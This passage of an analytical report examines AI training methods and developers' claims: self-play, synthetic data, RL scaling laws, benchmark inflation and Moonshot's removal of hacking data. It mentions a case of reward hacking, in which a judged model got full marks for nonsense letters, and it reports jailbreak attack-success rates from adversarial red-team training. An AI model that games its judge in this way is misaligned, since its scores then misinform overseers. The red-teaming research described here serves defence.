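| None | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| None | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Microsoft's method, larger attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

The Microsoft and Meta teams got very different scores for the same untrained model, apparently because they judged the answers differently, so these figures can't be used to rank their methods. Both methods clearly reduced successful attacks and barely changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

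Paulus and colleagues also measured how much the adaptive attacker contributed. When they trained the attacker only to use the right format, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% in full training. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and 49.5% without a technique that smooths out changes in the models. In this case, pairwise scoring and smoothing helped the defender more than self-play did.

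Microsoft's attacker ended up using only a few ways of framing its requests, and two techniques meant to prevent this did not help. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training against a diverse pool of defenders, which is how OpenAI dealt with the same problem. The agreement between the two companies' results is useful because outsiders can check Microsoft's on a small model but cannot check OpenAI's.

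### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof after it and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature 16 months later, describes the method.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so it needed many problems stated in Lean, but most mathematics exists only in ordinary language. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that a system based on Google's Gemini model turned about 1 million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written.

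Lean is nearly as reliable a verifier as the rules of Go, so reinforcement learning could reward the proofs Lean accepted without a human marking them. AlphaProof also generated many variants of especially hard problems and learned from those, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*.

AlphaProof is better described as reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks with an exact verifier than as self-play. Its main training does not meet the definition of self-play used here, because it had no opponent and its tasks came from existing problems. A press release from Nature Asia (2025) describes the 80 million statements as prepared before the reinforcement learning, so the translator was not learning alongside the prover. Practice on variants is closer to self-play, but would qualify only if the model writing the variants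 were a copy of the prover or trained with it.

It is also far from general. It works only on problems that a person or program has stated in Lean, and its developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia.

### Self-play for general ability

OpenAI is explicit about using self-play for safety, but its statements about general ability are much vaguer. The training section of the GPT-6 Astra system card states, "OpenAI reasoning models are trained to reason through reinforcement learning." This neither mentions self-play nor rules it out, because self-play is a form of reinforcement learning. In the GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI writes that agents are "already being used to improve the capabilities" of its next models, but that could refer to agents that write code or run experiments, so it doesn't confirm self-play.

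DeepSeek may have come closer to self-play without using the word, because it taught V4.1-Flash to construct tasks as part of the model's training. If the same model, or one trained alongside it, then practises on those tasks, this is self-play as defined here, in a released model and for general work. Searching developers' documents for "self-play" could miss such cases.

A developer's failure to mention self-play is weak evidence that the developer doesn't use it, because developers disclose so little about their training. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company uses self-play for general ability, and that a company doing so would mention it in one document out of ten. If the company then publishes a document without mentioning it, the outsider should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

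GPT-Red is not strong evidence in the other direction, because an attack either works or fails, while much general work has no such clear result. Developers also have more reason to publish some results than others. OpenAI gains trust by describing a safety method, but describing a method that made its models better at reasoning would help its competitors. Revealing that such a method had failed would also help them, because they could avoid spending money on it.

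## What insiders have said, and how far to trust it

Where developers' documents stop, much of the debate relies on what their leaders, researchers and former staff say in talks, interviews and conversations with reporters. Four questions help to judge these statements:

- Does the speaker have direct knowledge of the training in question?
- Does the speaker gain if people believe the claim?
- Is the claim specific enough to turn out false?
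- Has anything since confirmed or refuted it?

A speaker who gains from a claim may be right, but would probably have made it whether or not it was true, so listeners learn less from it. For the same reason, an admission that hurts the speaker's company deserves more trust. The fourth question matters most, but sometimes nobody outside the company can answer it. For example, SemiAnalysis gave a specific account of Claude 3.5 Opus as an unreleased teacher model, but no public evidence has confirmed or refuted it.

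### Is human text running out?

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had left it that May, told the NeurIPS research conference that AI had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and he compared its contents to fossil fuel. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, he saw three ways forward: agents, synthetic data (a "big challenge") and more computing power when a model answers. A news report reposted by Low (2024) adds that he thought existing data could still take AI further, but that the shortage would eventually force developers to train models differently.

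A few weeks later, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made a much stronger claim than Sutskever. "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training," he said, adding that this had happened "basically last year". PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) wrongly presented the two men as saying the same thing.

Musk's claim that AI has already used up all human-produced data can be checked, and it was probably false. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, compares it with a forecast by Epoch AI that developers would run out of public text between 2028 and 2032. (Epoch AI's own paper gives 2026 to 2032.) Epoch AI estimated the usable stock at roughly 300 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* used 22 trillion tokens, of which people wrote about 12 trillion, or 4% of that stock. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose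 only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so they may have used several times as much as the K2 Team, but using the whole stock would take 25 times as much human text as *K2-Horizon* used.

Good text is scarcer, though. The K2 Team put only about 15% of its web text in its top tier. Owners are also withdrawing material. Rogelberg cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which looked at 14,000 web domains used in training datasets and found that sources had restricted as much as 45% of the material in some datasets.

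Both men had something to gain. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised just over $1 billion, far less than the largest developers spend on computing, so its prospects depended on new methods mattering more than bigger clusters. Musk owned the social network X, whose posts become more valuable if public text runs out. Their knowledge was also limited. Musk could know what xAI had used but not what Google had used, and Sutskever's inside knowledge of OpenAI was seven months old.

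Developers have since said that pretraining still brings gains. In late 2024, The Decoder reports, Google's Oriol Vinyals said that making models bigger was no longer enough and that each improvement took exponentially more effort. But when Google released Gemini 3 a year later, he wrote on X that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He credited both pretraining and post-training, and added, "No walls in sight!" Dario Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast that Anthropic was still getting gains from pretraining. In September, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark told reporters that, judging by tests during pretraining, GPT-6 Astra was a bigger step up from GPT-5.6 Sol than Sol had been from earlier models.

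All three have direct knowledge, but they were also promoting their own companies' models. Even if they are right, they haven't refuted Sutskever, because pretraining can improve without any new human text if a developer uses more computing power, filters better, repeats good text or adds synthetic text. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has also said he doesn't accept that data is running out, because Gemini has trained on only part of the available video. Sutskever's point is most pressing for text, however. Dean attributed Gemini 3 to many small ideas, each worth perhaps 3 to 8%. Ten ideas worth 5% each would compound to a 63% improvement without extra data.

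Sutskever was therefore right that the supply of human text is limited. He gave no date for his prediction that pretraining "as we know it will end," so continued gains from pretraining are evidence against it but don't disprove it.

### Models that help train their successors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that the company would run out of human content. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that OpenAI should be fine once it got past the "synthetic data event horizon", the point where a model is good enough to make good training data. That May, he told an audience in London that he was "pretty confident that soon all data will be synthetic data". A year later he sounded much less sure. He told a United Nations technology conference that it would be very strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in.

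The first of these statements was vague but has held up reasonably well. OpenAI now reports synthetic data for text, images, audio and video, and nearly half of the K2 Team's pretraining text was synthetic. The prediction that all data would soon be synthetic has not come true for any large model with a published data mixture.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that he wasn't very worried about running out of data. He argued that developers with enough real data can build simulations that generate more of the right kind. A good example is AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems that his company had already published. It learned from 100 million synthetic examples, as Rogelberg notes. But a program can check a geometry proof, so the example supports his argument only for fields like mathematics.

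In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers, and its preferences supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than testimony that a model can help train another, because other researchers can repeat the procedure.

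A more recent claim is much harder to interpret. At a closed press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reportedly said that earlier models played a large part in supervising the new model's training. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributes the remark to Clark and writes that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which previous models played "a major role" in supervising training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes it to the company and uses the phrase "a significant role".

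Both reporters paraphrase the remark, so Clark's exact words are not public. Franzen also gives the size of the training cluster as 100,000 "DBUs", apparently a slip for GPUs (AI chips). Small differences in wording are therefore weak evidence of what Clark said. The two reports establish that OpenAI said something like this, but they come from the same briefing, so they aren't independent evidence that it is true. OpenAI does not repeat the remark in the main text of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

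"Supervising" could mean at least three things.

| Possible meaning | Public evidence that OpenAI does this | Effect on what Astra learned |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the training run for faults | Its researchers increasingly use agents for "monitoring runs" | Indirect |
| Scoring Astra's attempts | Its chief scientist says AI usually does the scoring in one main kind of alignment training | Direct |
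| Writing training material | Its EU summary names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Direct |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the evidence for the first meaning, and Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) provides it for the second. Both were published three days after the briefing. The word "first" best fits watching the run, because developers had used models to score answers and write training data for years. Clark also reportedly made the remark while discussing the size of the pretraining run, which fits that reading. But he may have meant that OpenAI used models to score answers or write data much more than before, and no public document rules this out.

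OpenAI's own figures make it unlikely that earlier models ran the training by themselves. The company reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. Yet people still decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

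Fortune (2026) describes this account as unusually detailed and notes that it has no named author. OpenAI benefits from looking advanced, but it gives specific figures and explains some of its methods. It also admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That admission is more credible than a boast, although a warning about a powerful technology can also impress investors.

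### Strawberry and Orion

The most famous reports about OpenAI's training came from unnamed employees. Enough time has passed to compare these reports with what OpenAI later released.

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a project called Q* ("Q-star"), which could solve school-level mathematics. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" in an interview with The Verge, which came close to confirming that the project existed. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the codename Strawberry. Reuters compared the method to one from Stanford in which a model attempts questions, keeps the reasoning that leads to correct answers, and trains on it.

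OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with three researchers who worked on Strawberry, confirms that the project led to o1. Reuters had been right about the purpose and roughly right about the method. Pachocki has since dated the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called "RLSlow". That was several months before the first Q* story, so the employees probably had a real advance to talk about. But he doesn't mention Q*, and the evidence linking it to Strawberry is mostly press reports and later retellings, such as the unsigned history by Neuron Makers.

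The suggestion that Q* helped cause Altman's dismissal has held up less well. In the September 2026 Stratechery piece *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman blamed "interpersonal tensions" for the events of 2023 and played down technological causes. He was close to the events but took Altman's side, so his account doesn't settle the matter.

Orion was the codename of a large model that many people expected to become GPT-5. Altman confirmed in February 2025 that OpenAI was releasing it as GPT-4.5 instead.

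| What the press reported | What became public | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry would write training data for Orion (The Information, August 2024) | OpenAI said that it had developed ways to train larger models like GPT-4.5 on data from smaller ones, without naming Strawberry | Partly |
| OpenAI planned to release Orion by December (The Verge, October 2024) | GPT-4.5 came out in late February 2025 | Not on the date |
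| Orion was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been, and might not be reliably better at coding (The Information, November 2024) | GPT-4.5 scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, against 31% for GPT-4o and 61% for the reasoning model o3-mini | Mostly, though coding did improve |

Altman called the report of a December release "fake news out of control". That sounded like a complete denial, but he didn't say which part was false. The model and its codename were real, and either the date was wrong or the plan changed.

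The report on Orion's modest improvement also led some people to conclude that pretraining had stopped working. If Vinyals and Clark are right about Gemini 3 and Astra, that conclusion was wrong. The employees may have described Orion accurately, but they couldn't know how later models would turn out.

### Sceptics with inside experience

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left the company for the second time in February 2024. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he raised several technical objections to the methods developers rely on.

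Karpathy objected that each sample of synthetic data can look fine even though the collection as a whole is "silently collapsed". He said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes, and that a model asked ten times to reflect on the same book chapter will give nearly the same response each time. A new model trained on too many of these responses, he said, will get worse. The problem is real, but developers can reduce it, as the K2 Team did with varied settings and retrieved documents.

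Karpathy also called reinforcement learning "sucking supervision through a straw", because a single score at the end of a long attempt rewards every step in it, including wrong turns. He still said that earlier methods were much worse. Having a model judge each step might help, but he described a case in which the model being judged got full marks for a string of nonsense letters. On-policy distillation avoids the single score but needs a suitable teacher. DeepSeek avoided AI judges for R1's reasoning tasks, which supports Karpathy's warning, but it later had a model grade its own work, which suggests that the problem may be manageable.

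Karpathy said that nobody had yet made self-play work for language models, and asked why one model couldn't set problems for another to solve. *Absolute Zero* had done this with a small model five months earlier, so his claim, taken literally, was already out of date. OpenAI has since shown with GPT-Red that self-play can work with a large model, though only for security. No developer has publicly shown that self-play makes a leading model better in general.

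Sutskever told the same podcaster a month later that self-play had appealed to him because it needs computing power rather than data. He thought the traditional form, in which agents compete, teaches too narrow a set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy. Noam Brown reaches a similar conclusion by asking what self-play optimises for. Sutskever had seen large-scale self-play at OpenAI, where, according to Pachocki, it was among the projects that convinced the company around 2017 to seek far more computing power.

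Karpathy's knowledge of OpenAI was 20 months old, but he had little to gain, because he was running an education start-up. More importantly, most of his objections don't depend on his access, because they concern methods that outsiders can test themselves.

Pachocki, who currently works at OpenAI, admits that today's algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. This is among the more trustworthy statements by a company leader, because it doesn't flatter OpenAI and it matches the gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between verifiable and open-ended work. However, Pachocki gives no figures for the size of the difference.

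### What Brockman would not answer

Before the launch of Astra, Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether the model came from a new pretraining run and whether OpenAI would release details of its size or architecture. "We're not talking about the internal details and architectures," Brockman replied, then said this was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

An outsider can't work out the training compute from that number alone. Running 100,000 chips would supply 72 million chip-hours over 30 days and 216 million over 90 days. The outsider would also need to know the type of chip and how much of its capacity the run used. Even then, the total would not show how the computing was divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

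Brockman's silence is weak evidence of what OpenAI is hiding. The company would probably refuse to give Astra's size whether it was ten times as large as GPT-5.6 or slightly smaller. Clark told reporters that OpenAI had pretrained Astra on the new cluster, which largely answers the pretraining question Brockman avoided. This suggests Brockman was following a general rule about technical details rather than protecting that fact.

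Brockman volunteered that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". A percentage would be far more useful, because listeners could reasonably take "so much" to mean 5% or 50%. He knows the true figure and has an interest in making it sound large.

Statements about motives are even harder to check. Pachocki now says that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning mainly to keep it useful for monitoring, and secondarily to prevent distillation. He has direct knowledge, and OpenAI has emphasized monitoring since then, which is consistent with his account. But safety is also a more attractive explanation for a company to give than preventing distillation.

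### Which kinds of claim hold up

Reports that a project exists have the best record, because a later release can confirm them. Strawberry and Orion were both real, and the press described their purposes fairly accurately. Release dates and broad forecasts did worse, including Musk's claim that training data had run out and Altman's prediction that all data would soon be synthetic. The record of unnamed sources probably looks better than it should, because people remember Strawberry, which became o1, and leaks about projects that OpenAI abandoned are hard to check.

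Outsiders mostly can't check claims about why a model improved. They could see that Gemini 3 and Astra were better than the models before them, but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining, synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Clark's remark about supervision has the same problem. Even with a full transcript, it would be hard to use unless OpenAI also explained what the earlier models did.

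## Why outsiders cannot test many claims about scaling

In a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what developers now expect from scaling. Patel said that three years earlier the public could see how pretraining improved with compute, but that RL had "no publicly known scaling law". Amodei replied that RL behaves just like pretraining. He said other companies had reported from mathematics contests that "how well the model does is log-linear in how long we've trained it", and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks".

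Log-linear means that every tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points to a model's score. A model that goes from 40% to 55% with ten times the training would need another tenfold increase to reach 70%. Amodei is in a position to know, but he gave no slope, range of compute or list of tasks, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim or use it to make a prediction.

He also didn't say whether the training tasks stayed the same along the curve. Elsewhere in the interview, he described RL moving from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and he listed the quantity and quality of data, alongside compute, among the few things that matter. A curve that compares successive models can look as straight as one from a single training run on fixed tasks, but it reflects better tasks as well as more training.

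Patel's remark was slightly out of date, because researchers, mostly at Meta, had published a scaling law for RL four months earlier. But that law came from open experiments and applies only if the model and its training data stay the same.

### Counting tokens that aren't alike

The standard scaling law for pretraining, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

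L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to the results of many smaller runs. The term A/Nᵃ shrinks as the model grows, and B/Dᵇ shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every word a person will write next.

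*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the size of the model and D is the amount of data. With a fixed computing budget, a larger model must therefore train on less data, and a scaling law helps a developer choose between a larger model and more data.

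The formula treats every token as equally useful. If b is 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, a fall of 19%. Now suppose a developer trained one model on 10 trillion human tokens and the next on the same text plus 10 trillion synthetic tokens. D has doubled, but the actual effect depends on how useful the synthetic tokens are.

| Value of one synthetic token | Equivalent amount of human text | Fall in the data term | Value of b that an outsider would infer |
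|---|---|---|---|
| 1/39 of a human token | 10.3 trillion | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| One human token | 20 trillion | 19% | 0.30 |
| Three human tokens | 40 trillion | 34% | 0.60 |

The first row uses the exchange rate implied by the Stanford experiments with heavily rephrased web pages. The rate in the third row is invented, but synthetic text might be worth that much if it covers something human text explains badly. An outsider who knows only the total would conclude from the first row that more data is almost useless, and from the third that it is twice as powerful as it is.

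Reported token counts can also mislead outsiders because they may include repeated text. A developer that trains four times on the same 5 trillion tokens can report 20 trillion, as can one that trains once on 20 trillion different tokens.

E is a problem too, because it depends on the text used to measure the loss, and models usually write more predictable text than people do. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on human text and 1.2 on synthetic text. If the developer changes the test text from all human to 45% synthetic, the average loss falls from 2.0 to 1.64, although the model hasn't changed.

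Developers can avoid these mistakes by fitting a separate law for each data mixture, as the K2 Team did, and by always measuring the loss on the same human text. An outsider would need to know how much human, repeated and synthetic text went into several models. The EU's form requires only the total, in very broad bands.

### OpenAI's curves without numbers

The best-known public evidence on RL is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1. One plots accuracy on AIME, the American school mathematics competition, against the compute used in training, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but OpenAI put no numbers on the horizontal axes, labelling them only as compute on a log scale. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the log scale makes progress look good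 when each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last.

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out how much compute was used anyway. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he found that each axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase, and a later version of the chart with relative numbers confirmed this. Relative numbers show that one point used ten times as much compute as another, but not how many chip-hours either took.

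A hundred times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times more compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

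Small errors in reading the chart greatly change the estimate. A gain of 33 points over a hundredfold increase in compute is 16.5 points for each tenfold step. At that rate, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times the compute. If the true values were 30% and 69%, the estimate would be about 1,200 times, and if they were 36% and 63%, about 28,000 times. The o3 chart gives about 7,400 times. Ord's 10,000 is a reasonable round number, but the first chart alone is too imprecise to establish it even to within a factor of several.

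Ord also explains why RL looked cheap at first. If o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's added 10%, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 times the cost of pretraining to 11 times. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap scaling ended.

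Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is too limited for strong conclusions. The charts have few points, the original axes have no numbers, and the slope can change with the training method. In one open comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o3, largely because of better and more varied tasks and environments. If so, some of the improvement that appears to come from more compute comes from better data.

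Outsiders can't even be certain what the compute axis on OpenAI's o3 chart measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers that it shows RL compute alone, because the chart's earliest version of o1 scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total compute would be very unlikely to score that high. The inference is sound, but OpenAI's presenters didn't confirm it.

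### A curve that bends

A score can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. At C_mid, the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B here have nothing to do with the A and B in the pretraining law.)

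Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The last column shows the forecast of someone who assumes log-linear gains.

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line through the first three points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 72.7% |

The first three points lie exactly on a straight line and cover a hundredfold increase, as OpenAI's first chart did. Nobody could tell from those points that the model has almost stopped improving. Amodei's claim could therefore be true of everything Anthropic has measured and still be a poor guide to its next training run. The later o3 chart covers a 10,000-fold increase, which rules out a bend this early, at least for AIME.

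To test their curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores closely followed the forecast. The whole project took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which few universities could afford.

The ceiling depended on details that a developer would rarely mention in public. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better with little compute also had lower ceilings, so someone comparing short runs could pick the wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with these results, notes that a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to match the 8-billion-parameter one.

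The formula applies only to a "fixed model and training data". Khatri and colleagues measured most of their scores on 1,000 mathematics problems set aside from the collection of 53,000 used in training. That is the right way to test whether a training run is predictable, but it gives little evidence of how the model will do on other work. They also found a consistent upward trend on AIME.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the straight line with the S-curve on a wider range of tests. The team trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly impossible to tell apart. The team then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics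 stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model also trained on coding levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

Changing less than a tenth of the training tasks thus seems to have changed which formula worked, though chance could be partly responsible because there was only one run of each kind. The forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning, and the average benchmark score was easier to predict than individual scores. Cheng and colleagues only doubled the compute, whereas successive models from leading developers can differ in compute by a factor of ten.

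Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied RL in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and found scaling laws that predicted performance well with up to 100 times more compute. The average game score was too irregular to extrapolate, so they compared trained agents on identical levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings like those in chess. In Craftax, ten times the compute added about 224 rating points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the agent trained with less compute 78% of the time.

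Even then, the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. Small game-playing agents are a poor proxy for Claude, but the result is a reason to ask which tasks Amodei's "wide variety" included, and whether Anthropic saw the pattern fail on others.

### Twenty points and two explanations

Suppose a developer's new model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor and scores 70 on a benchmark where the predecessor scored 50. The developer also improved its synthetic data between the two models. If gains are log-linear in compute and compute explains the whole improvement, another tenfold increase in compute should add 20 more points. If the better data explains 12 of the 20 points, the same increase should add only 8.

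| Training run | Score if compute explains everything | Score if data explains 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, old compute (the predecessor) | 50 | 50 |
| New data, old compute | 50 | 62 |
| Old data, ten times the compute | 70 | 58 |
| New data, ten times the compute (the new model) | 70 | 70 |
| New data, a hundred times the compute (the next model) | 90 | 78 |

The public sees only the predecessor and the new model, whose scores are the same under both explanations. But the forecasts differ, since reaching 90 takes ten times more compute under one explanation and about 300 times more under the other.

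Either of the two missing runs would settle the question in this simple example. In practice, the benefit of new data may depend on how much compute the developer uses. The new data might add only 2 points at the old compute, giving 52, but 12 points at ten times the compute. In that case, no single number describes how much of the gain came from data. The score for new data at the old compute is still the most useful figure for a forecast, because the next model will presumably use the new data too. A rise from 52 to 70 would mean that ten times the compute adds 18 points with that data.

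A developer may not need an extra training run to get this figure. It could publish the score that the new model had reached when training was one-tenth complete. For RL, this would be a fairly good substitute if both models started from the same base model and the tasks didn't change during the run. It works less well for pretraining, where developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so an unfinished model scores worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point.

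The outsider would also need to know how much compute each stage of training used and roughly what changed in the data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published all of this for any current model, although they probably have most of it. Developers choose their data by comparing small training runs, so they must at least have estimates of what the new data added.

### Other ways to gain points

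The figure of "ten times the compute" may itself be wrong. If the predecessor took 1 unit of compute and the new model took 10, but writing and checking the new synthetic data took another 15, the true increase is 25-fold. Even if compute explains the whole 20-point gain, each tenfold increase then adds only about 14 points.

Counting only a model's own RL compute can make RL look far more efficient than it is. Epoch AI estimates that the RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, yet the model's benchmark scores were impressive. Before RL, it had trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which a chart of its score against its own RL compute would leave out. In the same analysis, Epoch notes that OpenAI hasn't explained how it counts the compute for its reasoning models, and that even fairly open developers don't report how much compute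 they used for experiments.

Training tasks can also resemble the benchmark. Some may be paraphrased test questions, which the usual searches miss. A model can write thousands of practice tasks of the same type and format without seeing the test, perhaps because the developer asked for tasks like those its previous model failed. This isn't cheating, and a model trained on these tasks may have learned the skill. But the benchmark then measures how well the model does what it has practised, and is no longer a good guide to how well it does other work.

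Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions closely resemble the new model's synthetic training tasks. The previous model got half of those 40 right and half of the other 60. The new model gets 37 of the 40 right and 33 of the 60. Its overall score rises from 50 to 70, but on the unfamiliar questions it improves only from 50% to 55%. Outsiders can't calculate the two results separately without the training tasks, though the developer could publish them.

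The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this split would often be informative. RL on mathematics consistently improved results in mathematics, but its effects elsewhere varied. After training on the same problems, the scores of the Qwen model and a Gemma model moved in opposite directions on many benchmarks outside the training area.

A developer can also choose which results to report. OpenAI gave three scores for o1 on the same AIME problems. The model got 74% with one attempt, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI labelled all three clearly, but a company that compared its old model's single-attempt score with its new model's score from 1,000 ranked attempts would show a gain of 19 points even if the new model were no better.

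The number of attempts a model gets can even reverse the conclusion about whether RL helps. Like Yue and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues often found that RL raised scores with a single attempt but lowered them with many. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A developer could make RL look like a clear success or a mixed one by choosing the benchmark and the number of attempts.

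Selecting the best-scoring version of a model can inflate its score without any intention to mislead. If chance typically moves a benchmark score by about 2 points, a developer that tests five equally good versions and releases the highest scorer will overstate its ability by about 2.3 points on average. That is small compared with a 20-point gain, but large enough to decide many of the comparisons in launch announcements.

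### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot published a comparison of the kind developers usually keep private. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional post-training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that it used "substantially larger post-training compute" across hundreds of subject areas. The model also got steadily better at breaking into software as post-training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed this to security material in the general mid-training data and some of the RL tasks.

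Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then used an internal benchmark to compare versions trained with and without the security data. In each task, the model gets a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for Kimi K3 and a competitor.

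| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The change of data doubled the share of tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved its score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. An outsider who compared Kimi K3 with its successor would have seen a gain of 57 points before the change or 48 after it, and might have credited either gain to extra compute.

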